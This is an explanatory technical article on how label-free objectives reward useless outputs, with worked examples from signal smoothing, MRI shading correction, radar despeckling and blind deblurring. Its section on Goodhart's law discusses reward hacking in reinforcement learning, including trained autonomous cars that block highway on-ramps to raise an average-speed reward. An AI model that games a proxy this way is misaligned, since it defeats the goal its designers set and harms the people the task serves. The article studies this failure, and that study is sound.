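# Degenerate solutions to label-free objectives in AI training and evaluation

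## Scores without a reference and how a useless output can win them

Engineers usually train and evaluate machine-learning systems by comparing their outputs with ground truth, which is the correct answer or a measurement that people trust to stand for it. A label-free objective is a score computed without ground truth, from outputs alone or from outputs and inputs together. Examples include how even the brightness of an image is, how smooth a map of distances is, and how often a language model gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Such a score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the quality they care about.

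People use these scores when labels cost too much, arrive too late or cannot exist. Cost is the most common reason. *GERIS* (2026), a paper on training images for licence-plate readers, deals with a collection of noise patterns too large to sort by hand into harmless and ruinous ones. It proposes having people label a small random sample and an algorithm label the rest. Some training methods go further and use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own answers treated as correct. In computational biology, labels often arrive too late. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers often have to pick a model before using it on the molecules or protein variants it is meant for, so nobody has yet observed its error on them. A noisy photograph often has no clean original, because no camera recorded the scene without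 the noise.

A label-free objective can serve for training or evaluation. In training, an optimiser adjusts the model step by step to improve its score, often over many thousands of steps. In evaluation, people use the score to rank models or outputs that already exist. Ranking doesn't change the outputs, but picking the best scorer from many candidates is also a search for high scores, so it can favour the same useless outputs as training.

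Those winners are degenerate solutions, meaning outputs or whole models that score very well on the proxy while failing at the task. Some are trivial solutions, which either ignore the input and return a constant or return the input unchanged (the identity). A blank image scores perfectly on evenness, and a model that gives the same answer to every question scores perfectly on consistency. Distorting solutions do depend on the input, but they raise the score by damaging its content, for example by smoothing away real detail in a photograph. Collapse is the process in which training or optimisation drives outputs to a trivial solution. Proxy gaming, the broadest term, means raising the proxy without raising the quality it stands for, whether or not anyone intends it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, researchers call this reward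 hacking or, as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) notes, specification gaming.

### An example with four numbers

An engineer wants to clean a noisy signal of four readings, 2, 4, 3, 5. The true values are 2, 3, 4, 5, but she does not know them. She knows only that noise makes neighbouring readings jump about, so she scores each output by its roughness, the sum of the squared differences between neighbours, and looks for a low score. The noisy signal scores 2² + 1² + 2² = 9, and the true values score better, at 3. But any flat line scores 0, the lowest possible score.

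The usual repair is a data-fidelity term, the part of an objective that penalises departure from the observed data. Here it is the sum of squared differences between the output x and the signal y. With a weight w on roughness, the whole cost is

cost(x) = Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² + w · Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)²

Roughness now acts as a regulariser, a penalty that the engineer adds to an objective to favour or exclude certain kinds of solution. Each term has a trivial solution when minimised alone, which is a constant for roughness and the unchanged signal, noise included, for data fidelity. When the terms are combined, each penalises the other's trivial solution, and the weight w sets how strongly roughness counts. Returning the signal unchanged gives a total penalty of 9w. The best flat line sits at 3.5, the average of the readings, and its penalty is 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² = 5 at every weight, so it beats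 the unchanged signal when w is above 5/9. The true signal has a penalty of 2 + 3w, so the flat line beats it too when w is above 1.

| Output | Roughness | Departure from signal | Cost at w = 1/2 | Cost at w = 3 | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 3, 5 (signal unchanged) | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 27 | 2 |
| 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 (mild smoothing) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (the truth) | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 11 | 0 |
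| 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 (flat line) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At w = 1/2, the mildly smoothed line minimises the objective over all possible outputs, and it has half the squared error of the raw signal. As w grows, the minimising output approaches a flat line, though it is never exactly flat at a finite weight. At w = 100, all four values lie within 0.02 of 3.5. Neither term determines what the weight should be. To learn that 1/2 helps and 100 ruins the signal, the engineer would need true values for at least a few signals.

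The same objective can also produce a distorting solution. Suppose the readings are 2, 2, 5, 5, with no noise and a real jump in the middle. Their roughness is 9, the same as the noisy signal's. Replacing the jump with the ramp 2, 3, 4, 5 cuts roughness to 3 for a departure of 2, so the ramp beats the correct, untouched readings whenever the weight on roughness is above 1/3. The ramp follows the input and keeps both end values, but it removes the jump. The same ramp was the correct output for the noisy signal, and its roughness is 3 in both cases.

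### Three conditions for the failure

A degenerate solution comes out of a system only if three things hold together:

1. a bad output scores at least as well as the right one;
2. the method is able to produce that output;
3. the optimiser reaches it.

The engineer can prevent the flat line at any of these points. She can change the score by adding the data-fidelity term and keeping w below 1, so that the truth scores lower than the flat line. She can keep roughness as the only score and restrict the method. For example, a program that replaces each reading, once, with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours returns 3, 3, 4, 4 for this signal and has no setting that would flatten it. She can also keep both the score and the method and stop the search early. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the output a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest, goes from the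 signal to 2.5, 3.25, 3.75, 4.5 in one step of size 1/8. This is close to the truth, but after thirty such steps every value is within 0.01 of 3.5.

Each remedy researchers use against degenerate solutions, in both image correction and language model training, removes one of the three conditions. Stopping early is the engineer's least reliable option, because the flat line still has the best score and a longer or better search will find it.

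### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

The worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The familiar version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this reformulation in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it in 1997. Neither version provides a test for whether a given proxy is at risk.

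Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied one for reinforcement learning. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Write J₁ for the proxy reward and J₂ for the true one. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains some π and π′ with

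J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if the set of policies contains a pair, π and π′, for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true quality. Otherwise, it is unhackable. The same definition applies to smoothing if we replace policies with outputs. Replacing 2, 3, 4, 5 with the flat line improves the roughness score from 3 to 0 but makes the result worse.

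The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

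Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that once Π contains all policies, including random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts along which value rises. If the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's, and the available policies fill a region with some volume, then some step within that region raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. With a finite set of policies, informative unhackable proxies do exist, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line, a small correction that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes to the original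 theorem.

The definition covers only part of the failure. The two inequalities express that a worse output outscores a better one, and Π stands for what the method can produce, but the definition leaves out the optimiser. Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy does well or badly. The definition also excludes ties, so a proxy that gives every output the same score counts as unhackable even though it does not protect against a blank image.

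Since almost any imperfect proxy is hackable over a wide enough set of policies, Skalse and colleagues conclude that in practice designers have to limit the possible policies or control the optimisation. They explain that it is hard to control the optimisation by watching the score, because in several published experiments the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then dropped suddenly while the proxy kept rising.

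### Why a good correlation is not enough

A proxy can correlate perfectly with quality on the outputs people have examined, which is the usual evidence in its favour, and still give its best score to a useless output. In the smoothing example, suppose the truth is 2, 3, 4, 5 and noise of size e changes the middle readings to give 2, 3 + e, 4 − e, 5. The roughness is 3 + 6e² and the squared error is 2e², so roughness always equals 3 plus three times the error. Across any collection of signals with this kind of noise (the original 2, 4, 3, 5 is the case e = 1), the correlation is exactly 1, and the smoothest possible signal is the truth itself. But the best-scoring output overall is a flat line, and even the flat line closest to the truth has a squared error of 5. The evidence included no flat lines because this noise does not produce them, but an optimiser that minimises roughness does.

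Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart: selecting for extreme scores moves the system into a region where the observed relationship no longer holds. They separate it from regressional Goodhart, which needs no new region. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error, the highest values of M tend to include positive errors, so G is on average lower than M there. The size of this effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When extreme errors are much more common (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), proxy and goal correlate negatively among the top scorers.

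*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an extreme case in a more realistic setting, a traffic simulation that used average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two correlate under ordinary driving. But when a few autonomous cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. The true reward, which falls as total commute time rises, dropped from about −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380.

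Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition of Skalse and colleagues too strict to be useful and propose another. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hackable if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. From this they derive a penalty that grows with the distance between the situations and actions of the new policy and those of the base policy. Its recommended strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. At r = 0.9 that factor is still 0.44, so optimisation needs restraint even when the correlation is excellent. With the best version of the penalty, the traffic policy reached −1,150, which is better than ordinary driving and close to the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward.

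Choosing among trained models can go wrong in a similar way. Nagarsekar and colleagues trained 48 small neural networks at a time on biological prediction tasks and ranked them by the average squared activity of their internal units. Lower scores count as better, and calculating them requires no correct answers. On the molecular tasks, the score correlated modestly (about 0.16 to 0.35 after controls) with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. On a protein task, choosing by this score beat choosing by validation error in all 20 repetitions. But the network chosen had typically collapsed, with about 99.8 per cent of its units dead, meaning that they output zero, and it predicted almost the same number for every protein variant. Such a network has hardly any activity, so it gets a nearly perfect score.

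The problem was exposed by a null baseline, a method known in advance to be useless that is scored to check whether the measure distinguishes it from useful methods. The winners' error matched that of predicting the training average for every variant. Squared error against the correct answers did not expose the problem alone, because hardly any candidate on that task did better than a constant guess.

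*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people who might change their behaviour to get a favourable decision will usually find an accurate proxy hard to game, because it is hard to have the proxy without the quality behind it. The exceptions are proxies whose link to the quality is both nearly perfect and incidental. The argument applies poorly to a smoothing program, because a flat line is no harder for it to produce than the right answer.

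## Homogeneity scores in shading correction and speckle removal

Brain images from magnetic resonance scanners usually carry some shading, a gradual drift in brightness that comes from the scanner's coils and magnetic field and from the way the head sits in them. Shading matters because software tells white matter from grey matter largely by brightness, and white matter in a dim corner can look as dark as grey matter elsewhere. Tang and Jiang (2017), in *A Variational Level Set Approach Based on Local Entropy for Image Segmentation*, write the observed image I as

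I = bJ + n

where J is the true image, b is a field that varies slowly across the picture, and n is noise. A correction program estimates b and divides the image by the estimate, pixel by pixel. An ordinary scan contains no separate record of b, so the program has to work it out from the image, and a common approach is to look for a field whose removal makes the image more homogeneous.

One of several definitions of homogeneity is the coefficient of variation, σ/μ, which is the standard deviation of a set of pixel values divided by their mean. It is 0 when all the pixels are equally bright, and multiplying the whole image by a constant does not change it.

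Histogram entropy depends on how many grey levels the image uses and how often. If pᵢ is the share of pixels at grey level i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shading raises an image's entropy because it gives many brightnesses to a tissue that should have one. Likar, Maintz and colleagues (2000), in *Correction of intensity variations by entropy minimization*, tested entropy minimization on microscope images of muscle fibres. They reported that their method reduced existing brightness variations and introduced no new ones.

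The coefficient of joint variation compares two tissues, usually white matter (WM) and grey matter (GM):

CJV = (σ(WM) + σ(GM)) / |μ(WM) − μ(GM)|

A low value means that each tissue is even and that the two are easy to tell apart.

### A brain of four pixels

In a simple example, an image has four pixels arranged in a square. The top two are white matter with a true brightness of 100, and the bottom two are grey matter with a true brightness of 50. The coil picks up the right side 20 per cent more weakly, so the field is 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right. The scanner therefore records 100 and 80 in the top row and 50 and 40 in the bottom row.

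| Image (top row; bottom row) | Coefficient of variation, whole image | Entropy | Joint variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80; 50, 40 (shaded) | 0.353 | 2 bits | 0.333 |
| 100, 100; 50, 50 (the truth) | 0.333 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 80, 80; 50, 50 (contrast reduced) | 0.231 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 75, 75; 75, 75 (blank) | 0 | 0 bits | undefined |

Removing the shading improves all three scores, but the coefficient of variation improves only slightly because most of the variation in this image is the real difference between the tissues. Removing that difference too gives both the coefficient and the entropy their best possible values.

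A program can produce the blank image just by choosing a field proportional to the shaded image. Dividing 100, 80, 50 and 40 by 1.33, 1.07, 0.67 and 0.53 gives about 75 everywhere. The equation I = bJ + n permits this answer, since a uniform block of tissue seen through a brain-shaped field would produce exactly the same picture. Only the assumption that b varies slowly excludes it. If neighbouring values of the field may differ by a factor of at most 1.25, the true field just meets the limit, but the blanking field fails because it halves from the top row to the bottom.

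But the true image still does not get the best score. A field of 1.25 and 1 at the top and 1 and 0.8 at the bottom also meets the smoothness limit, and dividing by it gives 80, 80, 50, 50. This distorting solution removes the shading but also two fifths of the contrast between the tissues, so its coefficient of variation is better than the true image's.

Joint variation is undefined (0/0) for a blank image, so software that uses it needs a rule for that case. Any image flattened into two grey levels, one per tissue, gets 0, the best possible score, however close the levels are (76 and 74 will do). The true four-pixel image also has only two levels, but real white and grey matter vary somewhat from region to region, so a program that painted each tissue a single shade would score better than a perfect correction.

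The denominator must be a difference of means, as it is in *Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction of Structural MR Images* (Ganzetti, Wenderoth and Mantini, 2016) and in the documentation of the software function *nii.qc.cjv*. *Segmentation-based quality control of structural MRI using the CAT12 toolbox* (Dahnke, Kalc and colleagues, 2025), which credits the measure to a 2001 paper by Likar, Viergever and Pernus, prints a sum, which is almost certainly a misprint. With a sum, the blank image would score 0/150, a perfect 0, and the measure would no longer depend on whether the tissues can be told apart. The toolbox's own shading measure avoids this problem because it divides the spread of white matter by the smallest contrast between tissues.

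### Safeguards and the solutions they leave open

Most correction programs restrict the field by building it from a few smooth functions. Meng, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Brain MR image segmentation based on an improved active contour model*, write it as a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of smooth curves. Ji, Glass and Reddick, in *A Fast Entropy Minimization Algorithm For Bias Field Correction in MR Images*, also combine polynomials and search for the weights that minimise entropy. Polynomials of degree m need (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 weights in a flat image and (m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)/6 in a volume, which is 56 for a volume at degree five. A brain scan can have seven million voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels), so a field with 56 weights cannot match every fold of the cortex, and the correction cannot produce a blank image.

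The protection this gives depends on the anatomy. In the four-pixel image, even a degree-one field, a tilted plane with three weights, is too flexible. The plane 1.3, 1.1, 0.7, 0.5 turns the shaded image into roughly 77, 73, 71, 80, with a coefficient of variation of 0.045. This works because the boundary between the tissues runs straight across the picture, so brightness falls from top to bottom much as a coil's sensitivity might. In an actual scan, a smooth field can likewise remove any real difference that changes gradually across the brain.

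N4, a program in current use, also relies on smooth functions. It takes the logarithm of the image, which turns the multiplying field into an added one, builds the field from coarse splines (smooth curves joined end to end), and refines it in rounds to sharpen the histogram's peaks. Toufani, Dansereau and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Preprocessing for Robust Spinal Cord Segmentation in Cervical Myelopathy*, applied N4 to scans of 194 patients with compressed spinal cords. They judged their preprocessing by how accurately a neural network could then outline the cord, rather than by the evenness of the images.

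A smoothness limit also permits a constant field, which is perfectly smooth. Dividing by a large constant, such as 1,000, makes every pixel nearly black, and if the program counts grey levels in whole numbers, all four pixels round to 0 and the entropy is 0. Holding the mean intensity fixed prevents this, but it still permits a uniform grey image with the right mean, so programs need both constraints. Even together, they permit the loss of contrast described above, because rescaling 80, 80, 50, 50 to a different mean does not restore the ratio between the tissues.

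The brain-imaging software BrainVISA uses a data-fidelity term for the same purpose. According to BrainVISA's *Correct for the spatial bias in usual MR images*, its program minimises the sum of the corrected image's entropy, the squared differences between neighbouring values of the correcting field, and a distance from the original image. The distance term is meant to rule out the constant image. Someone has to set the weights, as with the noisy signal in the previous section. BrainVISA's *VIP Bias Correction* warns that outlier values in the corrected image can disrupt later processing, and recommends raising the weights of the regulating terms to as much as 100 if outliers appear.

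The remaining safeguard is to calculate the score inside one known tissue, so that true contrast between tissues doesn't count against a correction. White matter alone has a coefficient of variation of 0.111 in the shaded image, where its values are 100 and 80, and 0 in the true image. The blank image also scores 0. Joint variation breaks this tie because it penalizes the loss of contrast between tissues.

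Suppose the true brightness varies slightly within each tissue, with values of 102 and 98 in white matter and 52 and 48 in grey. An over-strong correction changes these to 81 and 79 in white matter and 61 and 59 in grey. The coefficient of variation improves in both tissues, from 0.02 to 0.0125 in white matter and from 0.04 to 0.017 in grey. Joint variation gets worse, rising from 0.08 to 0.10, because the gap between the tissues shrinks from 50 to 20 while the spread within them only halves. If the gap had also halved, joint variation would have stayed at 0.08, so it does not detect a loss of contrast that shrinks the gap and the spread in proportion.

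### Which score picks the best correction

Ganzetti and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They used the correction program in SPM12, a widely used package for analysing brain scans. The program has one setting for how strongly to penalise a complicated field and another for how smooth the field must be. The researchers multiplied a simulated brain by a known field, added noise, and ran the correction with eight values of one setting and thirteen of the other, for 104 combinations. For each of three indirect scores (the coefficient of variation in white matter, the same in grey matter, and joint variation), they picked the combination with the lowest value. They measured its error as the median difference over the brain between the estimated field and the true one.

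The results below are for a field that varied by 40 per cent and noise of 1 per cent. The rank correlation measures how closely each score's ordering of all the combinations matched their ordering by true error.

| Score | Error of the chosen setting, gradual field | Error, more variable field | Rank correlation, gradual field | Rank correlation, more variable field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint variation | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
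| Coefficient of variation, white matter | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Coefficient of variation, grey matter | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Choosing settings by the two coefficients of variation tended to result in weak penalties and little smoothing. Ganzetti and colleagues suggest that weak penalties let the field follow sharp changes in the image until it cancels real anatomy, which lowers the spread within a tissue and so looks like an improvement. This over-correction also reduces the contrast between tissues, which raises joint variation.

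All the errors are small. The program itself limited the field, and the scores were used only to choose among 104 outputs, none of them blank. The experiment shows that choosing by homogeneity within a single tissue favours over-correction, but it gives little indication of how much an unrestricted search would over-correct.

Joint variation was also the most sensitive of the three to noise. At 5 per cent noise it led to worse settings than the coefficients of variation did, probably because noise widens the spread in both tissues and hides the effect of the field. The size of the errors depended much more on noise than on the strength of the shading. Blurring the corrected image with a 1 mm filter before scoring it made joint variation much more accurate, but blurring by more than 2 mm made the field estimates worse.

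A score taken inside known tissue also requires a map of that tissue. The researchers had exact maps for the simulated scans, but for real scans SPM12 draws new maps at every setting. Scoring each correction inside its own maps would be unfair, because tissue would look more even if its map left out pixels with outlying values. Ganzetti and colleagues therefore built one pair of maps for all settings by averaging the 85 per cent that best matched a standard template. These worked nearly as well as the exact maps, while the template's own maps did much worse. Dahnke and colleagues found that simulated errors in the maps had very little effect on their white-matter measure, which uses only the interior of the white matter and smooths the values before measuring their spread.

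Real scans had no true field to compare with, so Ganzetti and colleagues took 42 scans, two from each of 21 people, and measured how well the tissue maps from each person's two sessions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the default settings, settings chosen by joint variation raised the overlap from 0.862 to 0.8675 for grey matter and from 0.9406 to 0.9432 for white matter. The gains are statistically significant but tiny. This check is also label-free, and a program that produced the same map for every scan would get a perfect overlap.

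Joint variation has since become a routine measure of scan quality. *IQMs for structural images*, part of the documentation for the quality-control program MRIQC, lists lower values as better and links high values to heavy head movement and shading. Using joint variation to measure scan quality is safer than using it to choose a correction, because nobody is adjusting the scan to lower the number.

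### The same score upside down in radar images

Radar images have a grainy pattern called speckle, which appears because echoes from many small reflectors within one pixel reinforce or cancel each other. Like shading, speckle multiplies the true image, but it varies randomly from pixel to pixel rather than slowly. The usual model is Z = XY, where Z is the recorded image, X is the ground's true reflectivity and Y is random speckle with an average of 1. Averaging L independent measurements, called looks, of the same scene divides the variance of Y by L.

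The standard score for a speckle filter is the equivalent number of looks (ENL), which is the squared mean divided by the variance in a patch of ground that should be uniform. This is the reciprocal of the squared coefficient of variation. A patch with the values 90 and 110 has a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, so its ENL is 100. If a filter changes the values to 99 and 101, the variance falls to 1 and the ENL rises to 10,000, and if it changes both values to 100, the ENL is infinite.

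*Guided patch-wise nonlocal SAR despeckling* (2018) states that the equivalent number of looks (ENL) should be as large as possible after filtering because the filtered patch ought to approach a constant. A constant patch has an infinite ENL, which is the correct result within the patch. But the score ignores everything outside the patch, so a filter that replaces the entire scene with its average, including roads and buildings, also scores infinity. In *Unassisted Quantitative Evaluation Of Despeckling Filters*, Gomez, Ospina and Frery (2017) write that it is well known that over-filtering easily produces large values. They add that a plain moving average would do well in a test confined to featureless areas.

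### Looking for the scene in what the filter removed

Their alternative is to examine what the filter removed by dividing the original image by the filtered one, which gives the ratio image. A perfect filter returns X, so the ratio is Z/X = Y, which is pure speckle with no pattern. If the filter has blurred a building, the building's outline appears in the ratio image.

If a scene has true values 100, 100, 50, 50 and speckle of 1.1, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, the radar records 110, 90, 45, 55. Dividing the recorded values by the true scene gives back the speckle. Dividing them by a uniform image of 75 gives 1.47, 1.2, 0.6, 0.73, in which the bright and dark halves of the scene are still visible.

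Gomez and colleagues replaced visual inspection of ratio images with two measurements. In areas that look uniform, they compare the ratio image's average with 1 and its ENL with that of the original image. To find leftover structure, they sort the ratio image's values into eight levels and calculate homogeneity, a measure of how similar neighbouring pixels are that reaches 1 when all neighbours match. They then shuffle the pixels at random 100 times and calculate it again. Shuffling pure speckle doesn't change its homogeneity, because its pixels are independent, but shuffling destroys outlines, so a change in homogeneity means that part of the scene remains in the ratio image.

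They compared four filters, known as SRAD, E-Lee, PPB and FANS, on a radar image of San Francisco Bay:

| Filter | ENL in one uniform patch | ENL in another | Change in the ratio image's homogeneity after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAD | 365 | 674 | 4.9% |
| E-Lee | 59 | 130 | 3.9% |
| PPB | 464 | 164 | 0.4% |
| FANS | 216 | 3,295 | 0.04% |

PPB is the best filter on the first patch, followed by SRAD, but FANS leads by a wide margin on the other. The shuffling test clearly separates SRAD from the other filters, and Gomez and colleagues also judged by eye that SRAD had over-filtered the image. Yet SRAD had the smallest error of the four when measured only by the averages and ENL values of the ratio image, because those measurements cover only the uniform areas and most of the damage was elsewhere.

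On a simulated scene with known ground truth, FANS had the highest ENL (489 in the background, against 91 to 115 for the other three filters), the least structure in its ratio image and the best match to the true edges. A high ENL is therefore compatible with good filtering. But FANS also had the lowest peak signal-to-noise ratio of the four, a measure that falls as the total error against the true image grows. The two comparisons with ground truth thus ranked different filters first, and the ratio test had the same winner as the edge comparison.

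Gomez and colleagues then used their combined score as a target, searching for the FANS settings that scored best on a radar image of Niigata, Japan. The chosen settings left less structure in the ratio image and raised the ENL from 8.1 to 12.6. They took this as evidence that the score can guide filter design without ground truth. The better score does not support this conclusion, because the search selected for it. Their remaining evidence is the ENL and a visual inspection.

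A worthless output can also pass the ratio test. Suppose a program generates random speckle and divides the radar image by it. If the generated speckle is 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, the recorded values 110, 90, 45, 55 become about 122, 82, 41, 61, which are further from the truth than before. The ratio of the original to this output is exactly the generated speckle, which has the right average, the right variance and no pattern. No sensible filter works this way, but a search free to produce any image could find this output. The ENL and the ratio test can each detect the other's worst failure. Here the ENL drops from 100 to about 25 in the bright half, and the ratio test detects the blank image that has an infinite ENL.

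### How researchers judge speckle filters now

Recent papers differ widely in how far they guard against a blank image. *Self-Supervised Score-Based Despeckling for SAR Imagery via Log-Domain Transformation* (2026) uses the ENL, averaged over uniform regions of four test images, as its only numerical score, alongside visual inspection. Its method scores higher than the alternatives on every image, which its authors take as a sign of better smoothing in uniform regions. That conclusion is reasonable, but the ENL doesn't measure how well the method preserves detail.

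*SAR-FAH* (2025) adds the mean of the filtered image, the mean of the ratio image and a measure of edge preservation. Without the edge measure, a blank image with the same average as the original would rank first, because it has a perfect mean, a ratio image that averages exactly 1 and an infinite ENL.

Other work relies on the ratio image. *Polarization Aware Deep Learning Framework for SAR Despeckling* (2026) reports its mean and variance, along with an index of its statistics and structure. *Closed-Form Nonlocal Shrinkage for Multiplicative Image Denoising and SAR Despeckling* (2026) adds up three errors: how far the ratio's mean is from 1, how far its variance multiplied by L is from 1, and the average correlation left between its pixels. The total approaches zero when the ratio contains only the expected noise. Dividing the noisy image by invented speckle would also bring the total close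 to zero, but the paper also tests its filter on ordinary photographs with artificial speckle, where it measures the error against the clean original.

Ultrasound images also have speckle, and researchers score its removal in similar ways. *Speckle2Self* (2025) uses the homogeneity measure from the shuffling test, but applies it to the filtered image itself, in regions such as the thyroid where the tissue should look even. There is no shuffled version as a baseline, and a constant region gets the maximum score of 1.

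*IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026), also on ultrasound, reports a lower ENL for its proposed filter than for the competing filters, and describes this as consistent with more conservative filtering. That may well be right, but if a high ENL can count as better smoothing and a low one as better restraint, the ENL alone cannot show which filter is better.

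## Blind deblurring, where the blurred photo can outscore the sharp one

When a camera moves during an exposure, each point of the scene leaves a small smear on the photograph. If the smear has the same shape everywhere, the photograph y is

y = k ∗ x + n

where x is the sharp image, n is noise and k is the blur kernel, a small grid of weights that describes the smear. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using the weights in k. Blind deblurring, or blind deconvolution, means recovering x when k is also unknown. As with shading in brain scans, a program has to split one picture into two unknown parts, and endlessly many splits reproduce the picture.

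One such split pairs the untouched photograph with a kernel that has a weight of 1 at its centre and 0 everywhere else. Convolution with this kernel changes nothing, so the pair reproduces y exactly. Researchers call this trivial solution the no-blur solution.

The usual objective adds a regulariser to the data-fidelity term:

cost(x, k) = Σ (k ∗ x − y)² + w · Σ |g|ᵃ

Here g runs over the image's gradients, the differences between neighbouring pixels, and w is the weight on the penalty. The exponent a sets the relative penalty on large and small gradients. Most gradients in a photograph are tiny and a few are large, and exponents between 0.5 and 0.8 fit this pattern best.

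The weights in k must be non-negative and add up to 1. Without that rule, a program could repeatedly halve the image's pixel values and double the kernel's weights, which leaves k ∗ x unchanged while the gradients shrink towards zero. The rule prevents this collapse towards a black image but still allows the no-blur solution. If there is no noise, the true image and the no-blur solution both have a data-fidelity term of 0, so the one with the smaller gradient penalty has the lower objective.

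### A thin line and an edge

A thin bright line has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 along a row of pixels. A blur that averages each pixel with its two neighbours turns the line into 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0. The same blur turns the edge 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. The gradient penalties are as follows.

| Signal | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin line, sharp | 2 | 2 | 2 |
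| Thin line, blurred | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.79 |
| Edge, sharp | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge, blurred | 1 | 1.73 | 2.69 |

Blur has two opposite effects on the penalty. It splits a large gradient into several small ones, which raises the penalty when a is below 1, because three steps of 1/3 then add up to a larger penalty than one step of 1. It also mixes bright pixels with dark neighbours, which lowers the contrast and so the penalty. The edge keeps its full height, so only the splitting affects its penalty, and the sharp version scores the same as the blurred one or better. The line loses two thirds of its height, and its blurred version has the lower penalty at every exponent above 0.

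At a = 0.5, blurring adds 0.73 to the penalty for each edge and removes 0.85 for each line, so a picture with equal numbers of both has a lower penalty when blurred. Fine texture behaves like many faint lines, and a low exponent gives faint differences a large penalty for their size. At a = 0.5, a difference of 0.01 adds 0.1. Where neighbouring pixels alternate by that amount, the blur cuts each difference to a third and lowers its penalty by 0.042, so the reduction from eighteen of these barely visible differences outweighs the increase from one full-contrast edge. Photographs contain far more grass, skin and camera noise than clean edges.

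### How often the blurred version wins

Levin, Weiss and colleagues measured the effect in *Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms* (2009), using a photograph that they blurred themselves. At a = 0.5, the blurred version had the lower penalty in more than 97 per cent of 15-by-15-pixel windows and in every 45-by-45-pixel window. The sharp version had the lower penalty only in a few windows next to strong edges. More elaborate penalties, including ones that other researchers had fitted to natural images, gave the same result.

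Levin and colleagues also built a test set with ground truth. They photographed a scene with the camera fixed on a tripod, then loosened two of the tripod's handles and photographed it again with long, shaky exposures. Comparing the sharp and blurred shots gave them the true kernel. They combined four images with eight blurs, each 10 to 25 pixels across, to get 32 test photographs. Krishnan, Bruna and Fergus later compared penalties on this set at exponents of 0.5 and 0.8 in *Blind Deconvolution with Non-local Sparsity Reweighting* (2014), and the blurred images again received lower penalties than the sharp ones.

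Levin and colleagues scored each program by deblurring the photograph with its kernel, measuring the squared error against the sharp shot, and dividing by the error from the true kernel. A perfect kernel scores 1, and they found that results above 2 already looked wrong. A program that minimised the objective over image and kernel together produced small kernels close to no blur, with an error ratio of 15.2 on their example photograph. They acknowledge that the set leaves out camera rotation, which is part of real hand shake and smears the corners differently from the centre. They locked the tripod against it because most programs assume a uniform blur.

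Minimising the cost can fail even when the penalty describes the images accurately. Researchers often treat the penalty as a probability, called a prior, in which images with a lower penalty are more likely. Minimising the cost then means finding the most probable pair of image and kernel. Levin, Weiss and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding blind deconvolution algorithms*, proved that this search fails even if the images are infinitely large random draws from the prior. According to the restatement in *A Clearer Picture of Blind Deconvolution* (Perrone and Favaro, 2014), the no-blur solution has a lower cost than the true solution at any exponent above 0 if the true blur is wide enough.

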